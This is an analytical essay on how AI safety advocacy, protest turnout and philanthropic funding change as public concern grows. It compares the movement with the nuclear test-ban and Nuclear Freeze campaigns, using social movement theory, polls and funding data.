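# What happens to AI safety advocacy and funding when concern goes mainstream

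## What it means for concern about AI to become mainstream

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocates, donors and protesters who work to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them worry above all about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For two decades few people outside the movement had heard of this worry. Since 2023 it has spread to the general public, major institutions and officials, a process campaigners call mainstreaming.

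Most campaigners want their concern to become mainstream, since a cause that nobody in power takes seriously rarely gets laws passed. But sociologists who study older movements have found that acceptance can also harm a movement. Supporters may stop taking part, leaders may ask for less, and organisations may come to depend on the companies, officials or donors they set out to change. Whether any of this applies to AI safety depends on what "mainstream" means, and the word has at least four meanings.

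### Four meanings of "mainstream"

Agreeing with a pollster is the easiest way to show concern about AI. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article from late 2025, cites a survey in which 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. It also reports that protests by PauseAI US, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, are often very small.

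An issue is important to voters if it ranks high enough among their concerns to affect how they vote. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, which called for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, increased the number of Americans who worried about nuclear war. But by the 1984 election, public attention had moved to the economy, according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*.

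Access means that officials and executives meet a movement's people, consult them or hire them. A movement can have a huge following and use its access badly. The Townsend Plan, an American campaign for generous old-age pensions, quickly gained almost a million members in 1934 but could not present coherent testimony to Congress. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) attributes this to the organisation's focus on recruiting, which left too little effort for lobbying.

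Policy adoption is the hardest of the four to achieve, but groups sometimes get it with little campaigning. When the US Labor Department wrote its affirmative action rules around 1970, Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians benefited even though the organisations representing them had made little effort, while white ethnic groups campaigned for inclusion without success. A demand has to reach the agenda, survive drafting, pass, and then work in practice. Amenta and colleagues report that protest has the most influence at the first of these stages. This helps explain why an issue can get wide news coverage without leading to legislation.

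### How AI safety reached the public

AI safety advocacy began in a small circle with oddly close ties to the industry it worried about. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, a machine more capable than humans at any cognitive task. By 2005 the institute had turned to the dangers such a machine might pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up a second centre, the Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* recounts that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to his institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. From 2015, larger donors such as Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy arrived, and people with safety concerns took senior posts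 at OpenAI and later founded its competitor Anthropic.

The public began paying attention to AI risk after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the spring of 2023, Musk, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and many others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, left Google so he could speak about the risks. The heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement, drafted by the Center for AI Safety, listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments acted within months. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Britain held an international summit at Bletchley Park and set up a state institute to test advanced models.

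Fights over legislation followed. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy with a section on guarding against risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took that section as a sign of the community's political relevance, but noted that the pause letter had made headlines without slowing AI development. The European Union passed its AI Act the same year. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's order, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. California then enacted a narrower law based on disclosure. By late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its own act. Investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network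 of political committees that backs candidates friendly to AI development. A handful of activists went on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's London offices. During 2026 the argument spread to election campaigns and street protests, and AI companies made their own proposals.

Activists distinguish between the "inside game," seeking change from within institutions, and the "outside game," seeking it through public pressure on them. AI safety advocates played the inside game for about twenty years before they seriously tried the outside game.

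### Gamson's four outcomes

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson classified the outcomes of 53 American groups that challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the challenge or afterward. The two answers combine to give four possible outcomes.

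| | People it speaks for gain | They gain little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents accept the group | Full response | Co-optation |
| Opponents do not accept the group | Pre-emption | Collapse |

The sit-down strike at General Motors in Flint, Michigan, ended in 1937 with something close to a full response, as the company recognised the United Auto Workers as its members' union and raised wages. The Townsend Plan looks more like pre-emption. Its proposal to pay $200 a month to every American over sixty was never adopted, but pressure from its supporters influenced the Social Security Act of 1935, which set up federal old-age benefits on terms they had not chosen. The America First Committee is an example of collapse. It campaigned to keep the United States out of the Second World War and dissolved within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

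The idea of co-optation is older than Gamson and originally had a wider meaning. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed it in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), which *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) counts among his two most-cited works. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South, and used "co-optation" for the way an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to itself. He saw it take two forms. The authority ran its fertiliser trials through local farmers' associations, which gave the farmers a visible role and some of the work but little say over policy. This resembles Gamson's category, although the farmers had not been protesting. The authority also quietly gave the region's established agricultural interests real power over its farm programme,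 and its policies shifted towards theirs. Writers on social movements now mostly use the word for the absorption of a movement's people, language or demands in a way that reduces the pressure on the institution, which leaves out Selznick's finding that the absorbing organisation can also change.

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) points out that Gamson hardly used his four outcomes in his own statistics, which mostly treat acceptance and new advantages separately. Later scholars have largely dropped "acceptance" as a measure, since democratic governments recognise almost any group that organises. They also found "success" too blunt, because a group with very large aims can miss all of them and still win a good deal. AI safety also fits the scheme awkwardly because it claims to speak for everyone. The scheme is still useful for tracking movement between outcomes. In late 2023,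 company heads had endorsed the extinction warning and an executive order was in force, which together look like the start of a full response. Once the order was gone and only the endorsements remained, the American case had moved some way towards co-optation.

### Five mechanisms, and what would count as evidence

A movement can lose strength after acceptance for several reasons, and they leave different traces.

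Supporters may demobilise, meaning that they participate less actively, whether or not they still agree with the cause. One suspected reason is that a concession persuades members that someone else is now handling the problem. If so, turnout, membership and small donations should drop soon after the concession while agreement in polls holds steady. A drop that began earlier, or that was just as steep where nobody had conceded anything, would point to fatigue or a bad economy. A drop is not always a loss, because a law backed by an agency keeps delivering benefits until someone acts to stop it. Members who stop participating after winning such a law may have judged correctly, provided the law survives without them.

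The radical flank of a movement is the part whose aims or tactics the public sees as more extreme than the rest. Radical flank effects are the help or harm it brings to moderate groups by changing the whole movement's reputation. Mainstream acceptance makes a movement bigger, and a bigger movement has less control over who acts in its name. If the radical flank harms moderate groups, people who have heard of a confrontational protest should support those groups less than similar people who have not. If they support them equally or more, the fear of harm is misplaced, even if they dislike the protesters themselves.

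Donors may steer a movement through channelling or movement capture. Channelling occurs when the pattern of grants moves a movement towards professional, moderate work, even where donors give no orders. Movement capture occurs when a donor uses financial leverage to change an organisation's agenda. Both are hard to prove because donors naturally pick groups they already agree with. There is stronger evidence of influence when a group changes its programme in the donor's direction after receiving a grant, while similar groups without the grant don't change theirs. If a group was moderate before anyone funded it, the grant is mainly evidence of the donor's preferences.

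An advocacy organisation may narrow its agenda even without donor influence. Suppose it called for a halt to AI development in 2023, then settled for disclosure rules once ministers began to engage with it. That would count as narrowing, especially if its staff privately thought the danger was as great as ever. It would not count if new evidence had changed their minds, or if they treated disclosure as a first step and kept calling for a halt. Meyer and Laschever (2014), in *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America*, regard settling for less as a normal part of the struggle for inclusion and distinguish it from giving up.

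Selznick called absorption by institutions co-optation, and Meyer and Laschever list five routes for it: activists take government jobs, politicians borrow and redefine their ideas, legislatures pass laws that address their goals, new agencies take charge of the issue, and the movement's own organisations turn into professional lobbies. The process brings in people who can work on incremental change and marginalises those who cannot. In AI safety, the worry is called safetywashing, which means presenting work or commitments as safety progress when they do little to reduce the danger. The case that absorption is harmful is strong where a company hires its critics and adopts their vocabulary without changing its decisions, and outside criticism dies down, but weak where insiders have stopped or delayed something that would otherwise have gone ahead.

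Counter-mobilisation, the organised opposition that forms in response to a movement's growth, is a simpler alternative to each of these explanations. Meyer and Laschever think it is virtually certain to follow any successful mobilisation in American politics. The founding of Leading the Future is an obvious candidate. If a safety bill fails because its opponents outspent its supporters, the movement may have lost without becoming more moderate.

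### The limits of comparing movements

There are few historical cases to learn from, and scholars have not chosen them at random. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles, published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, on the political influence of 54 movements or movement organisations. Five American movement families (labour, black civil rights, feminism, nativism and environmentalism) accounted for 31 of the 54. Among analyses of the three most-covered movements in the set, 12.5% found weak influence or none, while 43% of the other analyses found weak, absent or negative influence. Comparisons between AI and civil rights therefore rely on one of the more successful movements.

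The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In *Protest and Opportunity*, Kolb notes that comparative studies of the campaigns against nuclear power repeatedly examined France, Germany, Sweden and the United States but neglected Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where campaigners had prevented any nuclear power plants from being built. He adds that researchers can't tell which of a dozen possible causes produced the outcomes when they study only four countries.

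Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governments shape movements as much as movements shape governments. Institutions may well prefer to embrace a movement that has already tired or turned moderate, and a historian could then mistake the acceptance for the cause of the weakness. Knowing which came first helps a little. Three quarters of the rise in black voter turnout in the American South during the civil rights years came before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, so the two laws cannot have produced most of it. But even when the order is clear, outside events may explain the outcome. Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's 53 groups and concluded that their organisation and tactics had made no difference, and that national crises had decided when they succeeded. Other scholars who reworked the same data sided with Gamson.

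Unlike nearly all the movements in this literature, AI safety began among experts and wealthy donors. The freeze campaign, the unions and the Townsend clubs had members first and sought access afterwards. Campos and Schiff class AI safety with other elite-led efforts, such as the open-source internet community, more than with mass movements. Because it had no mass base to lose, demobilisation in the ordinary sense can affect only the small number of protesters and volunteers who have joined since 2023. The larger danger may be that early acceptance keeps a mass base from ever forming, because the people who might have built one took jobs in laboratories and ministries instead. That would be much harder to detect than falling membership, since there is no earlier mass membership to compare against.

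## Campaigns against nuclear weapons and the loss of active supporters

Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the United States twice built a mass following, which AI safety has so far lacked, and both times lost it soon after officials began to take them seriously. Protest against nuclear testing faded after the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The Nuclear Freeze campaign brought nearly a million people to New York in 1982 but was losing momentum within two years. The risk of nuclear war is a close precedent for the risk that worries AI safety advocates. In both cases, scientists raised the alarm early, most people cannot see the danger for themselves, and rival governments fear falling behind one another. The two episodes are therefore a useful test of whether recognition causes a movement to lose its active supporters.

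### Why supporters stop taking part

The most obvious explanation is that concessions reassure people. The sociologist David Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that protest against nuclear weapons declines when political institutions appear able to manage the danger, even if they have not removed it. A movement therefore becomes harder to sustain when the government responds to it.

Other supporters stay worried but leave the work to someone else. According to an article in Resources, once Americans who care about pollution agree on the goals, they tend to leave the methods to their elected representatives. They want toxic waste sites cleaned up, but most know little about the law that governs the clean-up. A cause that nearly everyone supports is especially prone to this, because each supporter can see plenty of others who might act instead.

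People also tire of an issue. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about a serious problem. Then a dramatic event brings it to the public, who are both frightened and confident that the country can fix it quickly. In the third stage, they learn what a solution would require, including sacrifices by people who benefit from the way things are. Interest then fades as people get discouraged, bored, or too threatened by the subject to think about it, usually just as a newer issue arrives. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, though still more than before the public discovered it, and the agencies and programmes set up during the excitement usually carry on.

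Downs was writing about domestic problems, and he expected the cycle mainly where a minority suffers from a problem, a majority or a powerful group benefits from its cause, and it no longer makes exciting news. Nuclear weapons fit this only in part, since a nuclear war would hurt nearly everyone and, until one happens, few people suffer from the weapons directly. Meyer objects that theories of fatigue leave out what governments do. He argues that interest in nuclear weapons rises when policy makers frighten people and falls when policy makers return to something like the old policy.

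A movement can also lose the simple demand that held it together. Meyer observes that large movements form around demands short enough to fit on a placard. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) attributes much of the Freeze's appeal to a proposal that anyone could understand. Once a government responds with its own plan, supporters have to compare the two, and specialists take over the discussion again.

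### A decision rule

All of these explanations fit a simple rule. Someone who supports a cause takes part if

p × V + R > C

Here p is how much she thinks her joining raises the chance of success. V is the stake, or how much success matters to her. R is the personal reward of taking part, such as friendship or self-respect, and C is the cost in time, money and trouble. As an invented example, suppose a movement has 1,000 supporters who all put the stake at 100 and whose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 40.

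| | p | V | R | Joins if cost is below | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a concession | 0.20 | 100 | 4 | 24 | 600 |
| After the concession | 0.08 | 100 | 4 | 12 | 300 |
| After friends have left | 0.08 | 100 | 2 | 10 | 250 |

The concession persuades people that success no longer depends much on them, so p falls and half the participants leave. Those who remain enjoy the meetings less without their friends, so R falls and another 50 leave. Participation has dropped by 58%, but all 1,000 supporters still put the stake at 100 and would give a pollster the same answer as before.

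Leaving the work to others lowers p as well. So does defeat, since joining a hopeless campaign achieves as little as joining one that has already won. Boredom lowers R, and the loss of a simple demand can lower both p and R. If people decide the danger has passed, V falls, and fewer of them will tell pollsters that the issue is important.

The rule is awkward because one more person at a march of a million changes almost nothing, so a realistic p would be close to zero for everybody. People who march must either overestimate their influence or go for the reasons covered by R. If most go for those reasons, a movement can lose members by becoming dull or quarrelsome, even without any concession.

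### The test ban of 1963

Radioactive fallout made the campaign against nuclear testing urgent. An American test series in 1954 spread ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and caused illness and death among Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, was turning up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) went public in 1957 with a large newspaper advertisement and drew thousands to a rally in New York in 1960. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt in testing then in force. Women Strike for Peace, founded in 1961, quickly brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities.

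In September 1963 the Senate ratified the test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, documents how quickly the campaign then collapsed. Hundreds of delegates had attended the Student Peace Union's national conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965.

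These polls differ from the invented example, in which the stake stays constant, because they suggest that many Americans had come to see the danger itself as smaller or less pressing. They also don't isolate the effect of the treaty, because they were taken six years apart, with the Cuban missile crisis in between. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change of mood as early as January 1964 and attributed it to the treaty, the easing of the conflict over Cuba, and signs of better relations with the Soviet Union.

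Boyer thinks the public was partly right to relax, because the superpowers did seem less likely to use their weapons after 1963. But the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before it, and both sides built more sophisticated missiles. The physicist Bernard Feld called the treaty an "ecological blessing" and an "arms-control disaster."

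Boyer thinks two popular explanations for the apathy are inadequate. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people protect themselves from the thought of annihilation by "psychic numbing," a deadening of their feelings about it. Others blamed the Pentagon and its contractors for shaping public opinion. Both influences were present throughout the Cold War, so neither can explain why Americans worried in 1960, stopped worrying in 1965 and started again around 1980.

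Boyer's own explanation combines several changes from the period. The treaties gave an appearance of progress. Underground tests produced no fallout scares and nothing to show on television. Officials' enthusiastic promotion of nuclear power as the "peaceful atom" softened the bomb's image. A small circle of experts came to dominate nuclear strategy, and their theory of deterrence held that the weapons existed so that nobody would use them. The Vietnam War drew the attention of the press and activists. When Gallup asked Americans in 1969 to name the country's two or three most important problems, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

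The Vietnam War explains why the nuclear issue stayed dormant better than it explains the initial collapse. The Student Peace Union disbanded in 1964, before the major American escalation in February 1965. Some activists had already turned to Vietnam by then, including Students for Peace and Disarmament, a group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. SANE shifted later. At a board meeting in July 1966, nuclear disarmament was item nine on an agenda mostly devoted to the war, and in 1969 the organisation removed "Nuclear" from its name.

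Some of the best evidence that the test ban treaty reassured activists comes from a group that otherwise distrusted the government. Soon after the treaty's announcement, Students for a Democratic Society, the main organisation of the campus New Left, issued a manifesto that cited the test ban as a sign that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war and recognised the need for agreements with the Soviet Union. The students expected the same officials to fight smaller wars abroad, and decided to concentrate on those.

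SANE had also given its younger supporters little reason to stay. It relied on famous sponsors, advertisements and access to politicians. When a senator accused it of harbouring communists in 1960, it barred them from membership and revoked the charter of its Greater New York committee. Its student branch broke away. Many of the young people who had marched against testing went on to the New Left. Todd Gitlin, for example, helped lead a student march on Washington in 1962 and was president of Students for a Democratic Society by 1963. These supporters were still activists, but anyone counting only anti-nuclear groups would see their departure as demobilisation.

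Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* gives exhaustion after a decade of campaigning as another cause of the decline. With so many causes acting together, nobody can say how large the decline would have been without the treaty. Anti-nuclear groups in Britain faded at about the same time, but Britain had signed the treaty too, so the comparison doesn't show how much the treaty mattered. The treaty contributed to the decline by ending the fallout that had frightened parents, though it left the arms race in place. An AI law could similarly reduce active support for AI safety campaigns if it stopped the harms that people encounter every day while companies went on building more dangerous systems.

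### The Nuclear Freeze

Relations between the superpowers had worsened again by 1980, when the defence researcher Randall Forsberg and three peace organisations published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race." Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to ask both superpowers to stop together, because she thought most Americans would support that. The organisers put their headquarters in St Louis, far from the established peace groups of the East Coast, to help the campaign look mainstream.

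The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. Lawrence Wittner's history *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze in November 1980, and 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings did so in March 1982. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, in what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. More than 2.3 million people signed the campaign's petitions. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the other places. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72% in favour and 20% against, almost the same as in 1982. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

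Robert McFarlane, later President Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who set out to discredit the freeze around the country. Reagan said foreign agents had helped to start it, but the FBI found no evidence of this. The Republican-controlled Senate defeated the resolution. The Democrats put a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won the presidential election. News coverage had been dropping since 1983, and by the late 1980s the campaign had largely disappeared from view. In 1987 it merged with SANE to form the organisation now called Peace Action. Wittner gives no turnout or membership figures for these later years, so the decline is harder to measure than the rise.

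The administration attacked the campaign but also borrowed from it. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option," under which the United States would cancel its new medium-range missiles for Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. According to History News Network, the American official Richard Burt told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners. The administration had adopted it to weaken the protesters. In April 1982 Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war, and told those protesting against one, "I'm with you."

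The dates suggest that the Freeze movement's decline began with defeat rather than with Reagan's embrace of disarmament. After the movement lost the Senate vote and the presidential election, volunteers could reasonably doubt that another petition would help. An essay from the Foreign Policy Association argues instead that Reagan's embrace of disarmament weakened the peace movement, which lost sight of its narrower goal of freezing production. This may be true of the later 1980s, but the New York rally and the referendum victories came after Reagan had softened his language. The Soviet Union then walked out of the missile talks in late 1983, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985. As Meyer notes, American military spending was rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe while the Freeze declined, so people who left in 1984 had little sign that anyone was handling the problem.

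Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, explains the loss of supporters without relying on a movement's victory or defeat. He argues that the American constitution, as James Madison intended, copes with dissent by dividing power among many bodies. Challengers can enter some of these bodies fairly easily and find many places to take part, though their participation is often ritual. This splits up a movement, absorbing some of it and letting the rest dissipate. Meyer calls the components of this process marginalisation, depoliticisation and institutionalisation. Roughly, people who won't compromise lose influence, a moral and political dispute becomes a technical one, and protest becomes part of the routine of government.

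By November 1983 the Freeze had endorsements from more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and at least one chamber in 23 state legislatures. None of these bodies had any power over nuclear weapons. Volunteers could win vote after vote without changing a single missile order, which may have worn them out. But the votes also alarmed the White House. David Gergen, its communications director at the time, recalled that many in the administration saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of its defence programme.

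### Policy gains after the crowds had gone

Wittner thinks the Freeze succeeded. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement his predecessors negotiated. In the autumn of 1983, with protests spreading across Western Europe and the United States, he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in the Soviet Union in 1985, often met leaders of the Western peace movement and said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of anti-war organisations. By the early 1990s, according to Wittner, both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons and had reduced their arsenals. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) puts the world's stock at more than 56,000 weapons in 1981 and a little over 12,000 now.

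The zero option shows that a government can end up bound by a demand it adopted for tactical reasons. Gorbachev accepted the removal of medium-range missiles from Europe, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing that whole class of land-based missiles. Protesters had lost control of their proposal six years earlier, but they got most of what they had asked for. In Gamson's terms, co-optation had turned into new advantages without the movement having to take part.

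How much credit the campaigners deserve is less certain. Many writers credit them with influence. A University of Notre Dame article on disarmament (2025) argues that limits on nuclear weapons have usually followed social protest. Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race*, a review of a book by the historian Henry Maar, agrees that the Freeze changed both the debate and Reagan's policies, as the reviewer says he had already argued. When Wittner presented his case at the Wilson Center, a government historian and a retired arms negotiator broadly accepted it but disagreed with him on important points. Memoirs are of limited help because, as Meyer points out, political leaders prefer to take the credit themselves. The recollections of Gergen and McFarlane carry more weight because both men were trying to defeat the campaign. They establish that protest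 worried the White House, but not that Reagan would have refused Gorbachev's offers without it, or that Gorbachev, who had a failing economy to think about, would not have made them.

Either way, the largest cuts came after participation had declined, so the decline did not prevent them. Whether gains last without active supporters seems to depend on how much upkeep they need. The test ban's original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, never resumed testing in the atmosphere. Downs's prediction that new institutions outlive public interest also held for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the United States created in 1961 and kept as a separate body until the end of the 1990s. The agreements on missiles were more fragile. The United States withdrew from the 1987 treaty in 2019, and New START, which limited American and Russian long-range weapons, could not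 be extended beyond February 2026. Meyer describes a 2023 march on a weapons plant in Tennessee that seems to have attracted a couple of dozen people. A movement can perhaps stop campaigning once it wins a permanent ban, but it probably needs to keep its supporters active if it wins a limit that must be renewed every few years.

### What happened to the money

Foundations kept funding efforts to reduce nuclear risks long after the large protests ended. The grant-maker Ploughshares dates from 1981, and Carnegie Corporation of New York began its nuclear security programme in 1983. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation spent $460 million on nuclear security over three decades, then another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. This funding kept researchers and lobbyists at work through years when few Americans thought about the subject.

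The loss of active supporters also left the nuclear security field dependent on a few institutions. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Alexandra Toma (2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year, including about $15 million from the MacArthur Foundation. In 2021 MacArthur announced that it would leave the field after a final $30 million programme. It said it no longer saw how its strategy could reach its ambitious goals in the time allowed. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security suffered more than the other fields the foundation was leaving because it had so few other donors.

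Toma, who was urging new donors to step in, expected a shortfall of about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new money from Longview Philanthropy making up part of the loss. Total funding had already been falling before MacArthur left. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives yearly figures from a database of peace and security grants.

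| Year | Private funding for nuclear issues |
|---|---|
| 2016 | $45.9 million |
| 2017 | $72.9 million |
| 2018 | $83.7 million |
| 2019 | $49.8 million |
| 2020 | $33.5 million |
| 2021 | $27.2 million |

Some of the drop may come from grants that foundations had not yet reported, and a few large multi-year grants can distort a single year. The decisions of a few foundation boards are a more likely cause of a fall of two thirds in three years than a loss of public interest, which had been low for decades. Greater danger did not bring the money back quickly. Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons in 2022, but Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) still described support for research and training as having dwindled. Carnegie, by then the largest private donor in the field, was joining Longview and others to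 offer up to $10.2 million.

The new fund received nearly 500 applications in its first round. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 winners, which shared $5.44 million. The fund opened a second round in April 2026. The first-round grants pay for work such as modelling how a war in orbit might escalate, estimating the size of China's nuclear programme and arranging talks between officials. The recipients are think tanks, universities and specialist organisations. None is a grassroots group, meaning one whose influence comes from its members and volunteers.

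## Public concern and active support in AI safety

Most people in Britain and the United States agree with AI safety campaigners that AI needs tighter rules, but this wider concern has so far brought in few new participants. The campaigners' biggest reported protest up to early December 2026 drew about a thousand people, and they have never drawn crowds like those of the Nuclear Freeze.

### What people tell pollsters

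In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing the technology more slowly. This is a tougher test of support than asking whether laws would make people more comfortable with AI, because the question mentions a drawback, though few respondents would feel it themselves. In Britain, 89% wanted an independent regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15% thought there was already enough regulation. AI itself has also become unpopular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an early 2026 NBC News poll in which American voters' net opinion of AI (positive minus negative views) was worse than their net opinion of the immigration enforcement agency ICE.

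None of these questions is about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that studies how the public sees AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries in 2025. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among their worries about AI in every demographic group. The most common worry, at 60%, was that AI would replace human relationships, followed by job loss. Only 36% were worried about humans losing control of AI, compared with 67% two years earlier. If the two figures are comparable, concern about the movement's central subject almost halved while its leaders were publicising it more than ever.

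People may rank a worry low and still share it. In the same survey, 70% wanted humans to stay in control of decisions. Someone who puts extinction last may think it absurd, or may think it quite possible but worry more about a daughter who can't find work. Seismic also ranked worries about AI only against one another, so its list doesn't show whether people would put AI above the price of food when they vote. If people disagree with campaigners, campaigners have to change their minds. If the problem is low salience, they have to get people who already agree to care more. The polls point clearly to low salience on regulation in general, but on extinction the problem could be either one.

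The Seismic survey was also conducted before the subject received its most intense publicity. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) describes how long-standing worries then spread around the world. People surveyed in 2025 had heard much less about extinction.

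### How many people turn out

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is the best-known group calling for a halt to developing the most advanced AI systems. Two people attended its first British protest, held that year outside Google DeepMind's London office, as one of them recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026).

Crowds have grown since, but some counts are more reliable than others. The figure for London in February 2026 comes from a press release by PauseAI (2026). The figures for San Francisco come from journalists. Transformer gives one for a march in March; Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, for a protest at a large software conference; KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) for a walkout in October; and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) for a protest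 on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The largest figure, about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November, is the least reliable, because Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, names neither the city nor who counted the crowd. Mills also covers a London march on 5 December, and Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026) covers one in Stockholm the same day.

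| Date in 2026 | Day | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Saturday | London, OpenAI to Google and Meta | More than 300 |
| March | Saturday | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | A few dozen to a couple of hundred |
| 17 September | Thursday | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | About two dozen |
| 20 October | Tuesday | San Francisco, outside OpenAI | About two dozen |
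| November | Weekday | San Francisco, outside Anthropic | More than 100 |
| 21 November | Saturday | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | Saturday | London, BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds |
| 5 December | Saturday | Stockholm, Medborgarplatsen | Several hundred |

Protest turnout in San Francisco fell between March and October, while the public was hearing more about AI risk, but this may not mean the movement was shrinking. The March protest took place on a Saturday, and the two small ones on working days. The October protest was also one of many walkouts that Irreplaceable, a non-profit launched in August, had organised in 50 American cities and on college campuses under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". If San Francisco was typical, 50 such protests would have drawn about 1,200 people in total, though Los Angeles or New York may well have had larger crowds.

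Some campaigners hope for exponential growth. *One year of PauseAI UK* contains a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march on Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. At that rate, February's crowd of 300 would have grown to about 700 by late November, fewer than the 1,000 reported. But two rough counts are too few to establish a trend. Even if the trend is real, protests would take nearly six years to grow from 1,000 people to a million, and many PauseAI volunteers think they have far less time. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, who believes AI could cause human extinction within two years and has put her astrophysics degree on hold to campaign.

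Membership grew faster than attendance. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign in the fortnight after Coxon's warning, but gives no source for the number and doesn't explain what signing up involved. Before then, the international organisation had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Its French branch, one of the strongest, had a little over a hundred paying members. In the United States, where PauseAI US is a separate organisation, just over a thousand people had pledged to join a march on Washington linked to Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If 20,000 people signed up in September and everyone at the November rally was one of them, 19 out of 20 of those who signed up did not attend.

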